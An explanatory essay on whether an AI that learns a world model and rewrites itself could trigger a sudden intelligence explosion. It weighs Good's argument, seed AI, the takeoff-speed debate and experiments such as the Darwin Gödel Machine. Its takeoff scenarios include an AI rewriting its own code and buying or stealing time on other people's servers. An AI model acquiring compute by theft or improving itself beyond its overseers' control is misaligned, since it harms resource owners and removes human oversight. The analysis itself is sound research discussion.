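# Could AI that learns its own model of the world and rewrites itself cause a sudden intelligence explosion?

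## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI-driven improvement of AI keeps raising the rate of improvement. AI that is better at AI research helps build AI that is better at it still. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) uses the term for an acceleration that packs years of AI advances into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so the idea is now being considered well beyond the small group that discussed it for decades.

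A more specific version of the idea concerns a system that learns a world model from data. A world model is an internal representation that predicts what will happen next and what would follow from an action. A pedestrian uses one when she judges where an approaching car will be in two seconds and what would happen if she stepped out now. If the system can also reprogram the part of itself that does the learning, some writers expect a sudden takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human research ability to far beyond it in months or less, without a long run of intermediate systems.

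### Good's inference

According to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Alan Turing thought in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1959. The classic statement of the argument is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints its key paragraph.

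Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human and could design even better machines. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make.

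The inference supports one step of improvement. If human engineers design the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better at design than they are, it can presumably design something better than their best work, which is the machine itself. Even this is less certain if the engineers succeeded by luck or trained the machine without understanding how it works. An explosion takes many steps, though, and Good's definition doesn't specify how large the steps are or how long each one takes. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability and every later redesign adds half as much as the one before (10, 5, 2.5 and so on). Every machine would design a better one forever, consistent with Good's definition, but the total gain would never reach 20 points, so there would be no explosion.

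The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the improved system can design. Yudkowsky calls the quantity at issue returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a system gains by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. A student does something similar when she gives up a week of lessons to learn better study methods. She gains overall if the extra she learns in the remaining weeks is more than she missed, and she gains further if she has also become better at finding study methods.

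Yudkowsky describes three worlds that differ in these returns, all compatible with Good's paragraph. In an "intelligence fizzle", ability grows only with the logarithm of the effort a system puts into it, the easy discoveries are gone, and a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one. In an "intelligence combustion", AI labour gradually enters the economy and speeds up its growth, but no single system matters much compared with everyone else's efforts. His "intelligence explosion" rests on an AI being able to put its gains into the equivalent of bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level neural algorithms, which humans could never do with the gains from farming, science or computing.

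### From successors to a system that rewrites itself

In Good's version of the loop, each step produces a new machine. He expected the first to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and the later ones to be built by ultraintelligent designers on principles he declined to guess at. Yudkowsky moved the loop inside a single system, which he named seed AI. *Seed AI*, on the online forum LessWrong, defines it as an artificial general intelligence (a system able to handle the broad range of tasks that people can) that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It might start with minimal intelligence and reach human ability or more only after many rounds of rewriting.

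This lets a seed AI begin as a rather poor thinker, whereas Good's machine has to surpass every human before the explosion can start. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) argues that a poor start would be enough because natural selection, which has no foresight, built most of the human mind before there was any general intelligence to help. An AI with even primitive intelligence would already have a tool for building the rest.

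Self-rewriting also shortens the wait between improvements, because changing software doesn't require a factory. In the fast scenario that Yudkowsky sketched in 2013, the system first rewrites its own code, or buys or steals time on other people's servers. Once those immediate gains have made it clever enough, it invents a quick way to build new hardware.

Good's inference works because the machine is by definition a better designer than its makers. A seed AI that starts out as a worse designer than its makers lacks that guarantee, so the argument needs another reason to expect its first rounds of self-improvement to succeed. Perhaps its code contains easy gains that its programmers missed, or it can work through possible changes much faster than they can.

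### One program or a whole laboratory

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement, with or without human help. A machinist does something similar when she uses a lathe to cut the parts of a more accurate lathe, then uses that one to make a third. Self-modification is the narrower case in which one system changes its own code, its learning method or its weights, which are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. An AI that trains a separate, more capable system has built a successor instead.

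Self-modification and recursive improvement can each occur without the other. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give the example of a polymorphic computer virus, which keeps altering its own code but gets no better at anything. They reserve the term "strong" recursive self-improvement for systems that improve their underlying capability to improve, and they find no deployed system that has convincingly done so. A laboratory can also run the improvement loop without any program modifying itself. Its staff use today's model to write code and run experiments for the next one, while today's model stays unchanged. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher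 Toby Ord (2026) deliberately uses one term for both a system that improves its own files and a system that builds an entirely new one, whether humans do nearly all of the work or none of it, and whether the gains explode or quickly run out.

The two routes differ in generation time, which is how long a system takes to help make its successor. A baker who changes a sourdough recipe has to wait for the loaf to learn whether the change worked, however much she knows about flour. For AI, Ord puts the wait at seconds for redesigning a scaffold (the ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions), months for better methods of pretraining (the long first stage of training), and decades for a successor to the lithography machines that print today's chips.

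The changes an AI can make to itself fastest are also the most limited. It can quickly redesign its scaffold, but a better scaffold improves a fixed model only so much, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that such a system would take off by repeating the process. Changes to how a model learns go deeper, but they usually show their worth only after training, and Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. A seed AI would have to make these deeper changes as quickly as it can redesign a scaffold.

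Whoever runs the loop also needs compute, the processing power available for training AI, running it and testing ideas about it. For the baker this is oven space, which limits how many trial loaves she can bake in a day. The strength of the loop at a given moment is the AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which AI progress runs faster than it would if researchers had no AI help. At a factor of two, a year's progress takes six months. A constant factor of two would not be an explosion, which requires the factor to keep rising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states that for an explosion driven by software alone, the factor must keep rising even with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers.

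### Five premises

The full argument, for a sudden explosion that begins in a self-rewriting learner, rests on five claims.

1. General ability comes largely from learning a world model with a fairly compact learning method.
2. A system can understand and improve that method.
3. Each gain makes the next one large enough or quick enough for the process to continue.
4. Data, experiments and hardware do not hold the process back for long.
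5. The change comes suddenly, not through a long series of slightly weaker systems.

Under premise 1, one compact method underlies ability in chemistry, programming and negotiation alike, so one good rewrite of it would improve performance in all of them. Yudkowsky, who came up with the idea of seed AI, rejected this premise. He wrote in 2002 that intelligence expresses "a complex set of principles" through many interdependent subsystems, and he blamed AI's earlier failures on the search for a single essence of intelligence. So a person can believe in seed AI and deny premise 1. The improvements would then presumably have to come subsystem by subsystem, which makes a jump from one discovery less likely.

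Premise 2 could also fail because a system can run a learning method without understanding it. In an example from Yudkowsky, people remember a birthday party but not the hippocampus encoding the memory. An AI with access to its own files is better placed than people are, but being able to read billions of weights is not enough to know which changes would help. The premise has a strong form, in which one system does all this alone, and a weaker form, in which many AI systems and some human researchers do it together. Evidence for the weaker form can support the claim that a laboratory of AI systems and people could produce an intelligence explosion, without showing that one system could do so by rewriting itself alone.

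Premise 3 supplies the step that Good left out. The words "large enough or quick enough" matter because shrinking gains can still add up to fast progress if each turn of the loop also takes less time. What counts as a gain also matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output that a unit of compute yields on the automated tasks. Raising efficiency is like adding a thousand average clerks to an office, which is quite different from hiring a genius. Ord points out that much of the recent modelling tracks only efficiency, and he suggests "labour explosion" as a more exact name for what those models describe.

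The obstacles in premise 4 lie outside the system's own code. Chan and colleagues list shortages of compute and data, slow processes such as long training runs, and research tasks that resist automation. They also list diminishing returns, which belong under premise 3. The phrase "for long" is vague, and its meaning matters a good deal. A single three-week delay would hardly change the outcome. If every round of improvement has to wait two years for a new chip factory, the result may still be an explosion, but a far slower one.

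Premise 5 does not follow from the other four. In Chan and colleagues' account, AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, so each advance speeds up more of the work than the last one did. Everyone involved would see a series of steadily more useful systems. A sudden change needs a further condition, most naturally that self-improvement barely works below some threshold and works very well above it.

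Writers cite the evolution of the human brain in support of premises 1, 3 and 5. To some of them, the human brain looks like a larger ape brain of much the same design, which would suggest a general mechanism that responds well to more resources (premise 1). Yudkowsky argues that later gains in hominid intelligence did not require exponentially more natural selection than earlier ones (premise 3). Farming, science and computers all arrived within a small fraction of the time that hominids have existed, which looks sudden (premise 5). Much of this evidence comes from endocranial volume, the space inside the skull, which researchers use to estimate the brain size of extinct species. The record offers little evidence on premises 2 and 4, because natural selection did the redesigning rather than hominids themselves, and hominids did not have to wait for training runs.

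### Explosive, sudden and unlimited

Some definitions of an intelligence explosion include speed. *The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom, 2011) describes a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-comparable AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, treats speed as a separate question, and distinguishes a "hard" takeoff from a "soft" one only by how fast the process reaches its physical limits. The second usage is more helpful because the same feedback can run at very different speeds.

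The first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, illustrates how the speed of growth depends on the time each step takes, although Yudkowsky, who tells the story, warns against treating it as an argument by analogy. Each fission led on average to 1.0006 further fissions. A small share of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. The neutron count therefore doubled about every two minutes, and Enrico Fermi's team had time to watch it and shut it down after 28 minutes. With the same multiplication from prompt neutrons alone, which are released immediately, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast, entirely because each step would have taken less time.

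An intelligence explosion could likewise be real but fairly slow. In an illustrative calculation by Chan and colleagues, AI progress becomes ten times faster about a year and a half after AI research is fully automated, if current estimates of the returns hold and no other bottleneck appears. That would reasonably count as an explosion, but people could still test several generations of systems as it unfolded.

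A sudden change also doesn't have to go on forever. Some authors use "intelligence explosion" in a strict sense that requires growth to infinity in finite time, which certain growth equations produce. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects reality to follow such a curve all the way. He thinks it more plausible that progress speeds up while AI shortens the generation time, settles into a fast but steady exponential once that time can't get any shorter, and then levels off. If a system went from human research ability to a hundred times that in three months and then stopped improving, that would still be a sudden takeoff.

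The ceiling could be far below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord lists several limits that could come sooner: the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do, gaps in the training data, or some limitation inherent in the system that started the process. If he is right about the last one, two laboratories could each set off an explosion and end up with systems of very different ability.

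## Why might learning a world model bring a sudden gain in ability?

The main reason to expect a sudden gain is that, under premise 1, one improvement to a world model could help with many goals at once. This follows from how a system builds and uses such a model.

### How a system learns a world model and plans with it

The system observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and uses its world model to predict the next state. It then compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts the model to reduce the error. After many rounds, it can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model and carrying out the one with the best predicted outcome.

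Suppose a warehouse robot stands at one end of a corridor, with its charging dock seven tiles away and a staircase starting at tile 9. A short burst of its motor moves it one tile, and a long burst moves it three. Its model starts with the correct distance for the short burst but an estimate of two tiles for the long one. On a practice stretch, the robot tries a long burst and ends up one tile further than predicted. If it corrects its estimate by half the error after each try, the estimate goes from 2 to 2.5, then 2.75, then 2.875, and is soon close enough to 3.

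With the original guess, the robot would have planned three long bursts and a short one (2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7), travelled ten tiles and gone down the stairs. With the corrected model, it plans two long bursts and a short one, and stops at the dock. If somebody then moves the dock to tile 4, the robot can work out without more practice that it needs one long burst and one short one. A robot that had only stored the sequence "long, long, short" would have to practise again.

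The example also shows how errors add up. A mistake of one tile per burst became three tiles over three bursts. A 20-step plan that fails if the model gets any step wrong would succeed about 12% of the time with 90% accuracy per step, and about 82% of the time with 99% accuracy. Going from 90% to 99% means removing nine errors out of ten, which could take years of steady work, but someone who looked only at the success rate might think the system had suddenly learned to plan.

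### From board games to video

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a program that learned its own model of each game and used that model to search for good moves. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, had searched using the real rules. MuZero turned the picture of a board or screen into a hidden state, a set of numbers with no fixed meaning, and predicted only what it needed to choose a move, such as the likely outcome. It was superhuman at Go, chess and shogi, and had the best results of its time on Atari video games.

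The Dreamer programs practise inside their models. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents the third version, which learned more than 150 tasks without anyone retuning its settings for each. This is better evidence for premise 1 than MuZero's games are, because one learning method worked on so many kinds of task. The program was also the first to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch, which takes a long chain of steps such as gathering wood and making tools. However, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) reports that it solves the diamond challenge only occasionally, possibly because it lacks long-term memory.

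*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned a model of Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then improved its play by practising inside that model. Earlier Minecraft models would change the item in the player's hand or show buildings that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model simulated a wide range of interactions correctly and could take in six times as much recent play as they could. It was also a better starting point for copying human players than Gemma 3, a general-purpose model from Google.

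*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that by October 2026 people were using "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict future images and actions together. Much of the interest comes from robotics. For each possible arm movement, a robot can feed the movement and its camera image into a video model, then choose the movement whose generated frames end nearest the goal. The model doesn't have to get everything right, because a robot that stacks cups needs to predict where they will go but can ignore the pattern on the glaze.

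From 2019 to 2026 these systems handled a widening range of tasks, and none of them went from useless to generally capable in one step. This is some evidence for gradual progress, but it can't rule out a jump from an undiscovered learning method.

### Does a capable agent need a world model?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently just by sensing and reacting. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this can't work for agents that handle a wide enough range of long tasks. (An agent here is any system that chooses actions to reach goals.)

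The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent sees everything, has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the store room, then find the engineer". The agent can be imperfect. A failure rate of δ means that, on each goal, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would.

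Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues show that an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is one half and the agent is as good as possible, the error is at most 0.1 when the agent can handle 51 sub-goals in a row, and at most 0.05 when it can handle 201. If the agent instead succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.1 when it can handle 101.

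The observer gets the estimate by giving the agent choices between two incompatible goals. You could find out how often a gambler expects a bent coin to land heads in much the same way, without asking her. You would let her bet on either "at most three heads in ten" or "more than three", and keep changing the number until she switches sides. The number at which she switches is roughly how many heads she expects in ten flips.

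Richens and colleagues also tested this on agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the proof's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But an agent whose goals extend only to the next step doesn't need a world model.

The original result is limited because no one can see the whole world, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to a narrower set of goals. The proof also shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it.

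So there is a good mathematical reason to think that general agents need world models. But Premise 1 also requires a compact learning method, and the theorem doesn't explain how an agent acquires its model. It also doesn't suggest a jump in ability, because the guaranteed error falls smoothly, halving when the agent can handle about four times as many sub-goals. Richens and colleagues add that training a general agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and that some of the learning must happen at the speed of real interaction.

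### Do language models have one?

A large language model (LLM) learns mainly by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. Researchers disagree about whether this gives it a coherent world model. Some have trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then worked out where the pieces were from the numbers inside the networks. But this can't show whether a network would use those positions in a new task.

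Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most LLMs, on ten million simulated solar systems until it could predict each planet's next position almost perfectly. Johannes Kepler had reached a similar point in the 17th century, when he could forecast orbits from geometric patterns but couldn't say why planets followed them. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things.

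The team then gave the network a sample of the true gravitational forces and trained it further to predict the rest, which it did badly. When they searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions, they got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. Three of the five left out distance. A simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law all five times, so the task was possible.

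Othello gave a similar result. The networks chose legal moves more than 99% of the time, but when the team trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. Even so, the networks had learned something reusable. A transformer trained on Othello moves could then learn to tell which colour had more pieces with about 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without that training.

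Vafa and colleagues also tested three LLMs: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one a planet's positions and ten true values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor, although their training text would have included plenty of physics. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three LLMs, so I put much less weight on it than on the main experiment.

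These findings don't contradict the proof by Richens and colleagues, because the two teams mean different things by a world model. Richens and colleagues count anything that predicts the next state accurately enough, and the orbit network predicted positions very well. Vafa and colleagues look for a compact description that carries over to new tasks. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) treats the network's failure to find one as an open puzzle. Vafa and colleagues mention a different network that did recover the law of gravity, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

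Compact world models matter most for a sudden gain. A system that finds an underlying law can improve at all the tasks the law covers, including some it has never practised, while one that learns a separate rule of thumb for each task will mostly improve task by task.

### A method that looks weak until it works

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made perhaps the strongest recent case for a sudden jump. He thinks LLMs get nearly all of their power from imitating human writing, which makes them useful early, but he expects them to struggle to go far beyond what people already know. He thinks superhuman AI will come from a different learning method, closer to that of the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain.

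Byrnes thinks the cortex is more or less one learning method, repeated in about 100 million similar units, that starts with almost no knowledge. The genome has only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body, so the method can't be enormously complicated. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists still disagree about how the cortex works, so Byrnes thinks an important learning method has yet to be discovered.

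Such a method would look unpromising for most of its development. It wouldn't copy human answers, so it would have to build its understanding from nothing, and LLMs would meanwhile be better at almost anything a customer might pay for. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but very little more to go far beyond it.

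He offers his numbers as guesses. He thinks one consumer graphics card might be enough to train a system with human-level ability. Once the new method first does something impressive, he expects superhuman AI to take between zero and 30 more person-years of research, and no more than about two calendar years. A single training run might even go from the first impressive result to superhuman AI within a week. He thinks the method itself is probably five to 25 years away.

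None of this requires an AI that rewrites itself. Once people have the method, they can add more artificial neurons, run the system faster and make copies of it. Byrnes expects AI to help with AI research too, but only after most of the jump has happened. If his argument is right, it supports premise 5 through premise 1 and hardly relies on premises 2 and 3. Takeoff would then be sudden even if self-improvement worked rather badly.

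### Would a slightly worse version come first?

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) gives a general reason to doubt such jumps. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the real thing, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the economy and the balance of military power before the best version arrived.

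Paul Christiano expects a "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That is still much faster than today's growth, since output growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* contrasts this sort of path, where each generation of AI speeds up research a bit more, with one where a single key insight turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into true intelligence.

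By this argument, somebody in Byrnes's scenario would get the new method working while it is still very inefficient. Suppose the early version needs 1,000 times as much compute as the final one, and researchers double its efficiency every four months. They would need about 40 months to get it onto one graphics card. A company with a big data centre could run the inefficient version more than three years before that, and use it for AI research or anything else.

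Byrnes replies that researchers would find most of these savings early, while the method still seemed unimportant, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run that a few months of engineering could shorten. He also argues that a gradual takeoff would need some obstacle that lets AI do impressive work but keeps it from becoming superhuman even after hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of one.

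However, the brain's method could plausibly consist of, say, 20 separate tricks, each hard to discover and each adding some ability. Evolution works by small changes that usually have to be useful as they appear, so it probably didn't build something that does nothing until the last piece is in place. Even a simple idea can take a long time to develop. The core of an LLM is simple enough to explain in a few dozen pages, but getting from early LLMs to current ones took years of work.

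Byrnes can accept that worse versions will come first, but he doesn't think they will matter, because a half-finished brain-like system wouldn't do anything that LLMs can't already do. Engineers could try to combine the two by letting the new system learn from human text as well, but he thinks this would hurt more than help. A person who hears a sentence she doesn't understand asks what it means, whereas a system trained to imitate would learn to repeat it. That may be true of people, but engineers don't have to copy the brain exactly, and they would have a strong financial reason to look for a combination that works.

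Christiano's argument seems to me the better default, though it doesn't always hold. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large potential profits, and offers wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and perhaps nuclear chain reactions as exceptions. His own scenario requires several things, each of them possible, to all be true: LLMs stall, the missing method is simple and cheap to run, and its early versions are of little use.

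### Could one project pull ahead?

A fast takeoff could still leave many companies roughly level with each other. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008. Hanson expects AI to advance as most industries do, through many small innovations spread across many firms. Firms buy tools from one another, hire each other's staff and copy what works, so no single project gets very far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could matter much more than the rest, and that an AI able to improve itself could use its gains to improve further without sharing them. He expected a small group, rather than a large industry, to build the decisive system.

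How far one firm can get ahead depends on the size of each innovation. If progress consists of 100 innovations that each raise efficiency by 5%, together they multiply efficiency by about 130, but a firm that keeps ten of them secret is only about 1.6 times as efficient as a rival that has only the other 90. If one insight supplies the entire gain, whoever has it is about 130 times as efficient as everyone else.

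Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain the rise in AI training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which an earlier estimate had put at a factor of 22,000. They ran small experiments with and without the period's key innovations and could explain less than a factor of ten. They estimate that innovations they didn't test explain less than another factor of ten. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the same research, attributes most of the gain to a few innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. The most important was replacing an older type of network with the transformer.

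This counts against Hanson's view that most progress comes from small innovations, but it also gives little support to Yudkowsky's view. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 and other companies quickly adopted it, so even a very large insight did not give one project a lasting lead. The transformer's advantage also grew over several years, as companies spent more on compute.

Byrnes draws a different lesson from this research. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, he estimates that the core learning method of LLMs has improved less than tenfold in efficiency since 2018, not counting the switch to transformers. He takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to a given method's limits, in which case a new method would mature quickly too. He says the evidence is not very strong.

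One of Byrnes's examples could equally support Hanson. Training a model as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, cost about $43,000 at the time and $73 seven years later, a fall by a factor of roughly 600. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. On those figures, most of the saving came from sources other than better learning methods, and much of it from work that no single laboratory did alone. Byrnes would answer that most of these factors wouldn't apply to his brain-like system, because it needs little hardware and doesn't depend on large collections of human text.

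A lead also matters more in a faster takeoff. If going from human ability to far beyond it takes five years, a company that is two months ahead will see its rivals match most of its improvements. If it takes six weeks, the same company could finish before anyone else has started. If Byrnes's low compute estimate is right, such a lead would be harder to protect, since he thinks tens of thousands of groups could train the system once they knew how. The leader would have to keep the method secret until it had finished.

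## Can an AI system reprogram itself to become more capable?

AI systems already rewrite parts of themselves, and several have got better at a task by doing so. Nearly all of them rewrite only their scaffold, not the model inside it. That doesn't satisfy premise 2, which requires a system to improve its learning method.

### What can a system change?

The scaffold is the cheapest part to change. The system edits some ordinary code, runs the new version on a set of test tasks and compares the scores. Testing accounts for most of the cost. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) put the cost of testing at about $350 for 60 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software. For 60 smaller tasks from a test called Polyglot, on which they used a cheaper model, the cost was $5.

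Weights are harder to change because nobody can tell what a weight does by looking at it. The usual method is to adjust them by training the model further. To save money, engineers often leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of about 17 million weights, the adapter might contain 260,000. *SIA* (2026) describes a system in which an agent chooses between rewriting the scaffold and training a LoRA adapter. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), the model writes a program that edits its weights directly. Either way, the system has to run tests afterwards, including tests of things it could already do, because training on one skill can damage another.

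A system can also choose what it learns from. In self-adapting language models, a design from 2025, the model writes its own training examples, trains on them and gets a reward if its answers improve. Each attempt requires a short training run. A model that keeps learning from its own writing may also learn its own mistakes, so it needs an outside check on its work. Jiang Zhang and colleagues point to research on "model collapse", in which each generation of models produces less varied output than the one before. Even a small share of machine-written data can start the decline.

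Changes to training code can include a new optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights during training. The system can test a new optimiser by training a small model with it, but small tests can mislead. For example, the transformer's advantage grew as training runs got bigger, so a small trial would have understated it. *RSI-Opt* (2026) describes an agent that gets better at designing optimisers by inheriting tools and procedures from earlier versions of itself. Its own weights stay fixed, so a better optimiser would help the agent only if somebody used it to train a successor.

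Changing a network's architecture, or layout, usually takes the most computation. The old weights often don't fit the new layout, so the system has to train again from the beginning. This is why experiments so far rarely change the architecture.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change would be an improvement. It starts with a program for its task, a formal description of its own code and surroundings, and a measure of success called utility. While it works on the task, it also searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would raise its expected utility. The rewrite can change any part of the machine, including the part that searches for proofs.

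The proof has to show that switching to the new code now is better than keeping the old code and searching for longer, because the search might find an even better rewrite.

A machine could prove that some narrow changes to its own code are improvements, such as a new sorting routine that gives the same results in fewer steps, but it can't do this for every change. Suppose a rewrite first runs some other program, P, and earns extra utility if P ever finishes. The rewrite is an improvement only if P finishes, and Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

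The greater practical difficulty is that whether a change helps depends on things nobody can describe formally. Jenny Zhang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that gains a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how training prepared the model to use such tools, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Proving that the tool helps would require a mathematical account of how a model with billions of weights will use it on problems that nobody has written yet.

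### Testing instead of proving

A practical alternative to proving that a change helps is to test it and keep whichever version scores higher, but a high score can be due to luck. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks. If you tested 80 identical copies of it, the highest scorer would typically solve about 65% of the tasks. A system that simply kept the highest scorer would record this as an improvement, even though that copy is no more capable than the rest.

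The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best-known system of this type. It began with one coding agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions. Another model, OpenAI's o1, read a record of the agent's failures and suggested one improvement. The agent made that change to its own code, and the new version took the test. Any version that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The most promising versions took a longer test of 200 tasks, which reduced the role of luck.

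The chance of picking an agent was proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where a is its score, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of working versions it has already produced. An agent with a score of 0.5 and four such offspring gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent with a score of 0.4 and no offspring gets about 0.27, so the system is more likely to build on the weaker one. This gives a change that doesn't help at first a chance to pay off later. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

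After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. Among human-designed, open-source agents whose results the SWE-bench team had checked, the best solved 51% of the same tasks. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The successful changes were sensible engineering, such as letting the agent view part of a file, or make several attempts and have a model choose the best. The researchers also ran simpler versions of the system to see which parts mattered.

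| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| System always builds on the top scorer | 39.7% | 30% |
| System keeps only the latest version | 23% | 14% |

On the whole of Polyglot, the full system's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a smaller gain than on the 50 tasks.

The gains carried over unevenly to other models and tests. Running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23% to 33%. This agent also did much better than the starting agent on Polyglot. However, the agent from the Polyglot run barely helped other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, went from 32.0% to 33.3%. That run had used o3-mini, and many of the changes probably worked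 around weaknesses that Claude didn't share.

### A better score or a better improver?

A system can raise its score on a test without getting better at making the next improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a gain as recursive if the new system can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a greater one with the same resources.

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, does not clearly meet this criterion. It uses language models to write variants of a program, scores them automatically and builds on the best. The programs solve problems in mathematics and computing but do not change AlphaEvolve itself. One of those problems was to speed up code for training Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Its work can therefore help a successor, but only through the company's wider research.

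*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends comparing a system that rewrites itself with a copy that keeps its original improver. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers made this comparison by running a version in which the starting agent made every change. It reached 39% on SWE-bench, compared with 50% for the full system, and only about 33% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 51%. So the agents seem to have got better at changing themselves. But the comparison run cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full run, and better agents were often more expensive to run. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) avoids this difference in spending by giving every version the same budget.

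An agent that scores well may also produce descendants that perform poorly. A successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore chooses which agents to develop based partly on how their descendants perform.

Programming is a convenient task for these experiments because an agent that programs better can also edit itself better, an advantage it wouldn't get from reviewing research papers better. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can rewrite its own method of proposing changes. The system was tested on two tasks at once, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and writing the scoring rules that a simulated four-legged robot learns from. After 100 rounds, the typical score had risen from 0 to 0.71 on unseen papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 on an unseen robot task. When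 the original method proposed every change, the scores reached only 0 and 0.21. The starting score of 0 exaggerates the gain on papers, because the first agent got it by failing to give its answers in the required format.

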